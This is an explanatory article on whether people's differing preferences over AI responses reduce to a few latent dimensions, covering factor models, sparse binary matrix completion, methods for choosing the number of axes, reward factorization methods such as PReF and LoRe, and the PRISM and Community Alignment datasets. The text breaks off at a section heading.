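# Do people's differing preferences over AI responses reduce to a few dimensions?

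## What does it mean for differences between raters to be low-dimensional?

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements. A rater reads two or more responses to the same prompt and marks the best. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which responses people will like, and the developer then adjusts the LLM to produce more responses of that kind. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form fits a single scoring rule to all raters' choices.

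Raters, the people who make the choices, often disagree. They differ, for example, on how thorough an answer should be and whether a model should take a side on abortion. Researchers who want models to suit individuals therefore ask whether a few numbers per person, such as a taste for length or a political lean, would account for most of the disagreement. If so, the disagreement is low-dimensional, and users might be able to set a model to their liking with a handful of sliders. But each rater could also differ from the rest in a separate way, or the differences could be too faint or too unstable to measure.

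### A table with most of its cells empty

Raters' preferences can be recorded in a table with one row for each rater and one column for each pair of responses. A cell holds a 1 if the rater chose the first response in the pair and a 0 if they chose the second. Nearly all the cells are blank because each rater can judge only a small fraction of the pairs.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write preference data in this form. They assume that the table of choices comes from a second table of the same shape, which holds the probability that each rater would choose the first response in each pair. Each rater has a short list of numbers, and each pair has a list of the same length. To get the probability for a cell, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and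 1.

A thousand raters and a thousand pairs make a million probabilities, but if each rater and each pair is described by a list of three numbers, there are only 6,000 numbers to find. The table is low-dimensional if those 6,000 numbers predict the million probabilities well, including those in blank cells, but not if a decent prediction takes hundreds of numbers per rater. The length of each list is the rank, written K. Each position in a rater's list corresponds to a latent axis, a dimension that the analyst infers from choices rather than observes directly.

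### From scores to choices

The program that learns from raters is a reward model: it gives a response a score meant to predict how much people will prefer it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common way to build one, which is to take a trained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number. To get from scores to choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

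P(rater chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r is the score. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 for a lead of 1 and 0.95 for a lead of 3. Adding ten points to every score leaves every probability the same, so we cannot tell from pairwise choices whether a rater likes everything or nothing.

To allow for disagreement, one gives each rater u a separate reward and splits it in two:

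rᵤ(y) = s(y) + dᵤ(y).

The shared preference s is the same for every rater, and dᵤ is rater u's deviation from it. *From Social to Individuals* (2018) had already applied this split to crowdsourced rankings, with a common score for each item, personal deviations that only a small set of annotators might have, and a term for the habit of favouring one position in a pair. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to LLM responses. Its model gives rater u the weights w̄ + δᵤ, where w̄ is common to all raters and δᵤ is specific to rater u. Setting every δᵤ to zero makes the model treat all raters alike, and any drop in accuracy measures how much the deviations had improved it.

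### Four raters and one axis

Suppose four raters care only about quality and length. All four give quality a weight of 1. Raters A and B give length a weight of +1, and C and D give it −1. The table shows how often each would choose the longer of two answers that differ in length by one unit.

| | Equal quality | Longer answer better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (length +1) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| C and D (length −1) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
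| Shared preference alone (length 0) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The raters differ mainly when two answers are close in quality. If the answers are equally good, raters who like length tend to pick the longer one and the others tend to pick the shorter one. When the longer answer is also clearly better, all four usually pick it, so even knowing exactly who likes length would not change the best guess for any of them.

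The score gaps behind these probabilities are 1 and 3 for each of raters A and B, and −1 and 1 for each of C and D. The average gaps, 0 and 2, are the shared preference. Subtracting them leaves (+1, +1) for A and B and (−1, −1) for C and D. These are all multiples of (1, 1), so the raters differ along one axis, even though their rewards depend on two features. A model of the full rewards needs K = 2 because it must also include the weight on quality, which is the same for every rater.

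Disagreement alone is weak evidence of different tastes. A and B have identical preferences, but they will make opposite choices on 39% of pairs of equal quality because the Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as partly random. A and C will do so on 61%. Any method for finding axes has to detect the difference between those two rates, usually from very few choices per person.

The split between shared preference and individual differences also depends on who is in the sample. If three of the four raters liked length (+1) and one disliked it (−1), the average weight would be +0.5, with deviations of +0.5 for the three and −1.5 for the fourth. Length would then be both part of the shared preference and an axis of difference. Differences in decisiveness can also appear as an axis. A rater whose weights are all twice the average ranks responses the same way as the average rater and only chooses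 more consistently, but their weights still deviate from the average.

### What "dimension" can refer to

Much confusion comes from using one word for three different counts.

Responses vary in many ways. A reward model represents each one as a long list of numbers. Liu and colleagues report list lengths for a range of language models, from 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3, and Eldagla and colleagues use lists of 4,096. These lengths describe how finely a model represents text, not how people differ.

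Then there is the number of features that the shared preference uses. Accuracy, clarity, helpfulness and tone might all matter to everybody, and the list could be long without any two raters disagreeing. A survey by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, illustrates the point. Asked how important it was that a model be factual, fluent or helpful, participants gave average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. For whether a model should reflect their own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Factuality matters a lot to people and separates them little, while on value alignment they are spread across the scale. (These are stated opinions, and they correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for actual choices.)

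The relevant count here is the number of axes along which raters differ, which can be small even when the other two counts are large. In the worked example it is one. The number that shows up in the table cannot exceed the number of ways in which the available responses vary, so raters may differ along an axis that the table doesn't show. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model never writes the religious reply, no comparison will show who would have chosen it. Such gaps occur in practice. Across the models tested in the paper, only 15% of ordinary sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values.

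### The candidate answers

Low-dimensional could mean that raters differ along a few continuous axes. Shenfeld and colleagues assume this and write each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions shared by all raters, a technique called reward factorization. If they are right, 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) likewise reports that a relatively small subset of preferences captures much of the variation between people. This finding supports the idea of a few axes only to the extent that raters weight those preferences differently, because a short list of things nearly everyone wants would describe what raters have in common.

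Raters might instead fall into a few types, each with its own preferences and little internal variation. The four raters above fit this description as well as they fit a single axis, since two are at +1 and two are at −1. To distinguish the two accounts, we would need to check whether a larger sample included many raters between those values.

Raters might instead differ along many axes, each accounting for only a small part of the real differences between them. A rater's taste for bullet points would then not help predict their taste for caution or humour, and a short list of numbers would miss most of what makes that rater different.

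The remaining answer is that little stable difference between raters can be recovered. Eldagla and colleagues found that modeling individual deviations did not reliably improve prediction in either of the datasets they tested, though they note that this reflects what their method could recover and does not show that individual preferences are absent. Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale. Because the cases were selected for gaps of at least 15 points, they show that such inconsistencies happen but not how common they are.

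### The two main datasets

Much of the evidence about real raters comes from PRISM and Community Alignment.

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In the UK and the US they matched samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender; elsewhere they ran 33 country-specific studies and balanced them by gender where they could. The sample still skews White, Western and educated. After a survey, each participant wrote their own prompts for six conversations with LLMs: two on any subject, two related to their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't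 see. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and offered two responses at each later turn. The 8,011 conversations yielded 68,371 scored responses, which researchers convert into pairs. *PEBS* (2026), for example, uses 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants.

To keep length from affecting the scores, Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so a search for axes in PRISM would reveal little about personal taste for long answers. The dataset nevertheless remains a standard test in 2026. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants after two years to try models trained on their earlier ratings.

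Community Alignment is larger and newer. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Raters first judged responses to ready-made prompts and then to prompts they wrote themselves, each time picking one response out of four. To make the four differ, the researchers told a single model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. All raters had to complete ten training tasks, and the team removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality checks. Recruitment did not go entirely to plan, as 69% of the Indian raters were men and everyone needed some English. The dataset therefore includes smaller subsets, 2,215 people in total, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

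| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nov–Dec 2023 | Apr–May and Sep–Oct 2025 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Prompts | raters' own | ready-made, then raters' own |
| Record of each judgement | a score for every response | the best of four |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

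Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Eldagla and colleagues confuse this survey with the Community Alignment dataset when they describe the dataset as a 15,000-participant study.

Judgements are counted differently in the two datasets. In Community Alignment, a rater picks one response out of four, which shows that the winner beat the other three but not how those three rank. Each comparison therefore supplies three pairs with the same winner. Counting this way, Eldagla and colleagues get a median of 225 pairs per rater in a subsample of 200 people. Their test set for PRISM has a median of 15.

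The bottom row of the table matters most for counting axes. In PRISM, almost every column of the rater-by-pair table has a single entry because participants wrote their own prompts. Some questions recur, and Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked, in effect, whether God exists. They report that ratings within such clusters still differed from person to person. When each column has only one vote, a model with one axis (K = 1) can reproduce every choice by giving every rater the number 1 and each column a large positive or negative number to match its vote. Any estimate of the number of axes in PRISM therefore depends on a model's description of the text to link one person's prompts to another's. Community Alignment has columns that many raters share, but a column with votes from ten of the 3,603 raters is still more than 99% blank.

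## How can the number of dimensions be estimated from sparse votes?

The problem of counting hidden dimensions is much older than language models. In 1904 Charles Spearman had students' scores on several tests and wanted to know what underlying skills produced them. Estimating dimensions from votes is nearly the same task, with raters in place of students and pairs of responses in place of tests. It is harder because votes are yes-or-no and most rater-pair combinations have no vote.

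### Axes from a complete table

Suppose first that every rater has judged every pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting each pair's average from its column in the table, which removes the shared preference and leaves each rater's difference from the average. It then finds one number per rater and one number per pair whose products come closest to the numbers in the table. These products form a pattern, which is the first axis. PCA subtracts this pattern and repeats the search on what is left. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how much of the table's variation it accounts for. A standard method, the singular value decomposition (SVD), computes all the patterns at once.

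For the four raters who differed only over length, subtracting the column averages from their probabilities leaves +0.23 and +0.11 for A and B and −0.23 and −0.11 for C and D. One pattern reproduces all of these numbers, so every singular value after the first is zero. With real votes, these later values are never zero, because chance also produces patterns.

Factor analysis starts from an explicit model of where the numbers come from. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, writes it as

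xᵢⱼ = ηᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + … + ηᵢᵣλⱼᵣ + εᵢⱼ,

where ηᵢₖ is person i's position on factor k, λⱼₖ is the relevance of that factor to column j, and εᵢⱼ is noise. It resembles linear regression, except that nobody has observed the η's. The factors have to explain only what the columns have in common, while PCA also spends components on variation peculiar to single columns. PCA therefore usually needs more components than factor analysis needs factors.

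### Yes-or-no votes

The Bradley–Terry curve flattens near probabilities of 0 and 1, which can make PCA count too many axes. For example, three raters might agree about quality but give length weights of −2, 0 and +2. If two answers are equally good and one is longer by a unit, the raters choose the longer one with probabilities 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. If the longer answer is also better by 2, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The middle rater is exactly average in the first comparison but above average in the second, so the raters' deviations from the average aren't proportional across the two comparisons, and PCA finds two axes even though the raters differ only over length.

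Putting the axes inside the curve that gives the vote probabilities fixes this problem. Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, model the probability of a 1 in row i and column j as σ(dⱼ + aⱼ·fᵢ). Here dⱼ is the same for every rater, fᵢ lists rater i's positions on K axes, and aⱼ lists how strongly pair j depends on each axis. In preference data, dⱼ captures the preference that raters share, so K counts only the axes on which they differ. The same model is common in educational testing, and *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* (2026) notes that similar structures underlie logistic matrix factorization and PCA for binary data.

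Randomness in people's choices makes it possible to estimate how strong their preferences are. If raters always picked the response they scored higher, a mild taste for length and a strong one would produce identical votes. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) shows that without noise, even a complete table of votes is compatible with radically different sets of scores. With noise, raters pick a strongly preferred response more consistently than a slightly preferred one, so we can estimate the strength of the preference from how often they pick it. Davenport and colleagues tested their method on film ratings from 1 to 5, reducing each rating to a single bit. It did significantly better than standard matrix completion with the full ratings.

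### Blank cells

Low-rank matrix completion fills in the blanks in a table by assuming that a few axes generated it. The analyst looks for the numbers for each rater and each pair of responses that make the observed votes most probable, ignoring the blanks. A common way to find them is to fit the raters' numbers while holding the pairs' constant, then do the reverse, and repeat. Chen and Li cap the size of the numbers, since otherwise a rater whose votes all point the same way could end up with an infinite weight. Shenfeld and colleagues start from the SVD of the observed votes and then maximize the probability. When they started from random numbers instead, the results varied much more from run to run.

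For a square table with d rows and K axes, Davenport and colleagues prove that a number of votes proportional to K × d is enough for an accurate estimate. Chen and Li have a more general bound for a table of N raters and M pairs with n votes. The typical error in the estimated scores is at most a constant times

√(K × L / n), where L is the larger of N and M.

So the bound doubles with four times as many axes and halves with four times as many votes. The paper also shows that, given enough votes, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

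For PRISM, the bound in this formula doesn't shrink however many raters join, because each new rater adds new columns along with new votes. Almost every column has one vote, so n is about equal to M and the ratio L/n is about 1.

The solution is to stop treating columns as unrelated. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies reward factorization to a table with one column per response. There are far too many possible prompts and responses to list, so it replaces the table of basis rewards with a function that computes K scores from the text. In the simplest version, an existing reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, and a trained matrix turns this list into K scores. Votes on different prompts can then help estimate the same axis. But the model can only find axes that it can compute from its description of the text.

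The theory also assumes that, for a given rater and pair, whether a cell is filled doesn't depend on the vote that would go in it. Raters who skip pairs they feel unsure about would break this assumption, and their recorded votes would make them look more decided than they are.

### The noise edge

A table of pure noise also has singular values, so an axis needs a singular value larger than noise would produce. According to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the largest singular value of an N by M table of independent noise with variance 1 is about √N + √M. *Some problems in asymptotic convex geometry and random matrices* gives the same limit for independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, even if they don't follow a bell curve, so it covers votes coded +1 and −1 when both are equally likely.

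In this example, a matrix holds the votes of 1,000 raters on 1,000 pairs of responses, with 0 for each missing vote. On each axis, half of the raters lean one way and half lean the other. Raters follow their lean 73% of the time on a strong axis and 55% of the time on a weak one. The 73% is the rate at which raters who prefer longer answers chose the longer of two equally good ones. The table compares the singular value each axis would have alone with the noise edge, first for a complete matrix and then for 67 votes per rater, the median number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

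| | All cells filled | 67 votes per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Noise edge | 63 | 16 |
| Strong axis (73%) | 462 | 31 |
| Weak axis (55%) | 100 | 7 |

Missing votes reduce the singular value of a preference axis more than they reduce the singular values of the noise. When only 6.7% of the cells are filled, the axis's singular value falls to 6.7% of what it was in the complete table, while the noise falls only to about 26%, the square root of 6.7%. As a result, the weak axis that was clear in the complete table is lost in the noise of the sparse one.

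An axis somewhat below the noise edge can still be detected, because signal and noise combine in the observed table. But below a critical strength, the largest singular value settles at the noise edge, just as it would if the axis did not exist. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) describes this as a phase transition. Weak axes are also easier to detect in the imaginary table than in the real one, since every column in the imaginary table has about 67 votes. Finding one or two axes therefore doesn't rule out a long tail of weaker ones.

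### Choosing K

A classical method is to plot the singular values from largest to smallest and look for the elbow, the point where a steep drop becomes a gentle slope. Shenfeld and colleagues found an elbow at about six in the data they used to train their model on PRISM. Because the original raters had no prompts in common, the researchers had added votes from language models playing raters until each prompt had 50 votes, so most of the votes behind the elbow were simulated. Dobriban objects that the method depends on the judgement of whoever looks at the plot.

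Parallel analysis replaces that judgement with a comparison between the real table and shuffled copies of it. The analyst shuffles the entries within each column, which preserves the vote totals for every pair but breaks any link between a rater's votes on different pairs. The analyst keeps the first axis if its singular value in the real table exceeds a chosen percentile of the largest singular values in the shuffled tables. Later axes are tested in the same way until one fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and requires the real value to exceed all of the shuffled ones. A table with no axes would pass the first step about one time in 20.

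Shuffling has three weaknesses on preference data. First, shuffling a column in which everyone agrees changes nothing, so the analyst has to subtract the column averages beforehand to remove the shared preference. Second, shuffling turns a strong axis into extra noise, which can hide a weaker one. Dobriban simulated a table with two axes and kept the weaker one strong enough that the method would normally detect it. The method began making errors when the other axis was about four times as strong, and consistently found only one axis once the ratio reached about six. Third, shuffling doesn't work well on sparse columns. If we leave the blanks where they are and shuffle only the votes, a column with a single vote doesn't change, so the test is useless on the raw PRISM table.

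Chen and Li instead charge a price for every axis. They choose the K that minimizes

−2 × (log-likelihood) + K × L × log(n/L),

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed votes. In the imaginary table with 67 votes per rater, an extra axis has to raise the log-likelihood by about 0.03 per vote. That is roughly what we gain by predicting votes with 62% confidence, correctly calibrated, when the smaller model treats them as coin flips. The strong length axis gains 0.11. Chen and Li tested the rule on a personality questionnaire and got three factors, as the designers of the questionnaire had intended. In PRISM, though, n/L is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0. Extra axes would be free, and the rule would pick the largest K on offer.

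The most common method in work on language models is to hide some votes, fit the model with different numbers of dimensions (K), and see how well each version predicts the hidden votes. Accuracy on the votes used for fitting doesn't show how well a model predicts new ones. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the LoRe model to Community Alignment, it reached 99.5% on its training pairs but 61% on held-out pairs. Their own model, which penalizes large weights, reached 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs. LoRe nearly matched an off-the-shelf reward model at K = 1 but fell about three points below it at K = 5 and higher, while the penalized model stayed about three points above it at every K from 1 to 20. An analyst could therefore mistake the effects of overfitting for evidence against extra dimensions.

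The estimated number of dimensions also depends on how many votes each new rater gives. Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy on their augmented PRISM data improved little beyond six basis functions, but they fixed the number of votes at 40 per rater. Each extra basis function adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 votes. Even if a seventh axis is real, the added estimation error might outweigh its benefit at 40 votes but not at 400.

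All of these methods estimate the number of dimensions, but few studies report the uncertainty in that estimate. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) notes that statistical inference is still considerably less developed for partly observed binary tables than for linear factor models.

### Different axes, same predictions

Suppose raters differ in how much they value length and caution. If two responses differ by ℓ in length and c in caution, the score gap for a rater with weights w₁ and w₂ is w₁ℓ + w₂c. We can replace these two axes with (ℓ + c)/2, which is high for long, cautious answers, and (ℓ − c)/2, which is high for long, incautious ones. The gap stays the same if the rater's weights become w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. For example, if the original weights are 1 and 0.5, ℓ = 2 and c = −1, the gap is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on the old axes and 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 on the new ones.

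This holds for every rater and every pair, and for many other substitutions. If V is the matrix whose K columns are the axes and w is a rater's list of weights, the scores depend only on the product Vw. For any invertible K by K matrix R, we can replace V with VR and w with R⁻¹w without changing any prediction, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. R can turn the axes, stretch them or skew them towards each other. We can therefore infer from votes how many axes there are and which space they span, but not whether raters "really" differ in length and caution or in the two mixtures. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one could choose R to make a column resemble a named concept to any desired degree.

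Naming an axis therefore requires a rule for choosing one set of axes out of many, and the name depends partly on that rule. PCA chooses axes at right angles and orders them by how much variation they explain. Varimax rotates the axes until each has a few large entries and many small ones, which makes them easier to label. Eldagla and colleagues recommend applying an SVD to the individual deviations and then varimax. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large rater weights, which fixes the scale of the axes but not their direction, because rotating the axes doesn't change the length of a rater's weight vector.

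### Why K from one model can't be compared with K from another

Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. This rules out the many choices of R that would make some weights negative, but it also changes what K means. With signed weights, one column v for length can represent both people who like long answers (+1) and people who dislike them (−1). Without negative weights, the model needs a second column, −v, for the people who dislike them.

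Eldagla and colleagues saw this with simulated raters. With one column, the non-negative model predicted 51% of held-out choices, about as good as guessing, while the signed model predicted 89%. With two columns, the non-negative model also reached 89%.

Models also differ in where they put the shared preference. For the four raters who agreed on quality and split over length, the smallest sufficient K would be as follows.

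| Model | Answers equal in quality | Answers that also differ in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shared term for each pair, signed weights (Chen and Li) | 1 | 1 |
| Signed weights only (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 1 | 2 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to one (Bose and colleagues) | 2 | 2 |

In every row the raters differ along exactly one axis. K columns can represent at most K − 1 axes of difference when the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

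### How much one rater's votes can show

If a model predicts a share p of a rater's choices correctly, its accuracy measured on n independent choices has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 15 choices and about 3 with 225. With 15 choices, the 95% range runs from roughly 35% to 85%, so the model could predict that rater's choices worse than guessing or very well.

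The median of 15 pairs per rater that Eldagla and colleagues report for PRISM counts only held-out pairs, but their median of 225 for Community Alignment counts all of a rater's pairs, most of which were used for training and tuning. The 200 Community Alignment raters had 9,010 held-out pairs, or about 45 each, which would give a standard error of 7 points if the pairs were independent. But each choice produces three pairs, so a rater's 45 pairs come from about 15 choices, and the standard error is between 7 and 13 points.

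Estimates of a rater's position on an axis are just as imprecise. Suppose a rater has a length weight of +1 and every pair contains two equally good answers that differ in length by one unit. The standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.6 after 15 votes, 0.3 after 67 and 0.15 after 225. After 15 votes, two tight groups at +1 and −1 would look like one broad spread of opinion.

Pooling votes across raters can still reveal small average effects. Suppose that adding individual weights raises accuracy from 60% to 61%. For a rater with 15 held-out choices, the gain is less than a sixth of one extra correct prediction, which is too small to detect. Over the 15,754 held-out pairs in PRISM, it is about 158 extra correct predictions. If the two models' predictions differ on a tenth of the pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40, so 158 would be hard to attribute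 to chance. Because votes by the same person are related, a careful analyst would calculate the chance figure by resampling whole raters. The pooled result would show that individual weights carry some information, but not which raters they help, and a gain for some could hide a loss for others.

### When the estimate misleads

A low estimate of K can result from having too few votes, because weak axes fall below the noise edge and each added weight reduces accuracy. Collecting more votes would help with this, but not if the responses are too alike. If every long answer in the dataset is also cautious, preferences for length and for caution produce the same votes and appear as one axis.

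The numerical description of the text can merge axes as well. Eldagla and colleagues built directions for eleven concepts in the reward model they used and found that the directions for safety and values were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98 (1 would mean the same direction). By one measure, the eleven concepts amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions. They then built simulated raters from ten less similar concepts, and held-out accuracy stopped rising by K = 4. Four axes were enough to predict the raters' choices, so estimating K from accuracy would have undercounted the ten concepts behind those choices.

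Estimates can also be too high. An analyst who relies on training accuracy or places the elbow too late will count chance patterns as axes, and one who applies PCA directly to votes may count the bend in the Bradley–Terry curve as an axis. A rating habit can also pass every test for a real axis, because it is consistent across a rater's votes. Repeating the estimate on separate random halves of the raters helps identify chance patterns, which should not appear in both halves. An analyst can also repeat the estimate with a quarter, half and all of the votes. If K is still rising when all the votes are used, the estimate is probably too low for lack of data.

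## Do a few shared reward functions capture how raters differ?

The case for a few shared reward functions starts with how little data each person can provide. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each simulated rater, each model needed more than 500 comparisons from its rater to reach full performance, but the median PRISM participant made 19. If people's preferences are different weighted combinations of the same few reward functions, a developer can learn those functions from everyone's choices and estimate only the weights for each new user. Psychologists have similarly described people's musical preferences with a five-factor model.

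*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with scoring responses the same way for every user. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another, always giving the first leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Alternating in proportion to the responses' popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A model that adapted its response to each user could satisfy them all.

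Choosing separately for each rater helps only when the best choice differs from person to person. In the example of four raters who split over length, if two answers are equally good apart from length, the best common choice matches a rater's vote 50% of the time, while separate choices match it 73% of the time. If the longer answer is also better by 2, both strategies choose it for everyone and match 84% of votes.

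### Learning the functions, then the weights

Reward factorization writes rater u's reward for response y to prompt x as

rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ·φ(x, y) = wᵤ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵤₖφₖ(x, y).

All raters share the K functions φ and differ only in their weights w. In the four-rater example, φ₁ would be quality and φ₂ length, with weights of (1, 1) for two raters and (1, −1) for the other two. Earlier systems combined reward functions that researchers picked in advance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Here training produces the functions, and nobody has to name them.

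LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, computes φ by adding one trainable layer to an existing reward model. With K = 8, the layer has 32,768 parameters, and each additional rater adds eight more. Training fits the layer and all the raters' weights together. The training data must show which votes came from the same person, but no other information about the raters is needed.

For a new rater, the developer keeps φ fixed and fits only the K weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which can be solved quickly and reliably. Barreto and colleagues use the same two stages and call the common functions reward features. In their experiments, their method's advantage over a single common reward grew with the number of raters and with how much their preferences differed.

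Reward factorization can represent a rater who likes longer answers only up to a point, because φ can be any function of the text. For example, each rater might have an ideal length aᵤ and give an answer of length ℓ the score −(ℓ − aᵤ)². Multiplying this out gives −ℓ² + 2aᵤℓ − aᵤ². The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. The rest is a weighted sum of two functions, −ℓ² with a weight of 1 for everyone and ℓ with a weight of 2aᵤ. A rival method called PAL represents each rater as an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. By the same algebra, ideal points in a space of d dimensions need d + 1 functions, but the raters still differ along d axes.

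### Many raters or many votes?

Barreto and colleagues also work out how the number of raters limits what a reward model can learn. They bound the gap between a model's average loss, a measure of error, on its training votes and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters and n votes from each, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ).

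V₁ measures how much the loss varies among a single rater's votes, and V₂ measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra votes from the same raters reduce only the V₁ part. To see how much this matters, we can set V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Votes | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 100 raters, 100 votes each | 0.043 |
| 100 raters, unlimited votes each | 0.042 |
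| 10,000 raters, one vote each | 0.006 |

The bound favours asking as many people as possible for one vote each. But an axis is a link between the same person's votes on different pairs, so finding one takes many raters and several votes from each. If all raters wanted the same thing, separate rewards wouldn't help, and the more flexible model might need more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Choosing informative questions

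A new user won't sit through hundreds of comparisons, so PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, picks its questions according to what it doesn't yet know about the user. After each answer it estimates the user's weights again and computes the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ + βI.

The sum is over the questions answered so far. Δφ is the difference between the two responses' φ scores, p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first response, and β is a small constant that comes from the penalty on large weights. H measures how precisely the answers determine each combination of weights. A question with a predictable answer adds little to H because p(1 − p) is only 0.05 when one response's weighted score is 3 higher, compared with 0.25 when the user is equally likely to pick either response.

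For example, a user might answer five questions about pairs of responses that differ by one unit in length but not in caution, with p close to 0.5 each time. If β = 0.1, the entries in H are 1.35 for length (5 × 0.25 + 0.1) and 0.1 for caution. The uncertainty is the inverse, about 0.7 for length and 10 for caution, so the next question should contrast a cautious answer with an incautious one. With more functions, PReF finds the most uncertain combination of weights, which is the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, and generates two responses at opposite ends of that combination. In tests with simulated raters, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

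### How many functions did PReF need?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained PReF on two sets of simulated raters. For the first, which they call Attributes, they defined seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, formal and informal, or humorous and serious. Each rater was GPT-4o instructed to prefer two of these traits, and the possible combinations gave 84 raters. The researchers used K = 8, one more than the number of trait pairs, which leaves room for a preference that all the raters share.

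The second set used the profiles of the 1,500 PRISM participants, which covered their stated values, backgrounds and wishes for how a model should behave. The researchers kept 2,262 prompts they judged controversial. For each prompt, they took one existing response and had a smaller language model rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then voted on each pair while playing 50 different participants, producing about 110,000 votes and filling 3% of the table.

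They used K = 6, where the elbow fell and accuracy levelled off. They suggest that developers could check the elbow first to avoid training a model at every K.

Both methods used the same simulated votes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Six may be the number of distinct patterns that GPT-4o draws from a written profile, and the real participants could differ in more ways or fewer. The elbow can also miss weak axes. In a table of this size with 3% of its cells filled, an axis on which raters follow their lean less than about 57% of the time would fall below the critical strength and not show up in the plot.

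Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with these simulated raters, PReF did better than the instructions that PRISM participants had written for their ideal model. According to a language model acting as judge, responses that followed those instructions beat the default responses 62% of the time. PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five answers from the rater and 80% after ten.

### A test with 28 volunteers

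The researchers also tried PReF on 28 graduate students and postdocs in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalized version of it. The volunteers didn't know the test had two parts. They preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

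This is the best evidence for PReF, because the eight functions came entirely from GPT-4o's role play and were still useful for real people. But some volunteers chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the seven trait pairs included nothing that mattered to them. This variation fits the width of the interval, which is about twice what 420 independent judgements would give.

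The test doesn't show that the improvement came from tailoring answers to each individual. To personalize an answer, GPT-4o rewrote the default many times with random traits, and PReF picked the version that best matched the volunteer's weights. If most volunteers liked engaging and confident answers, for example, PReF would have picked such answers for nearly everyone and beaten the default without detecting any differences between volunteers. Showing each volunteer some answers that PReF had picked for someone else would have tested whether matching the individual mattered.

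### Allowing for uncertainty about each rater

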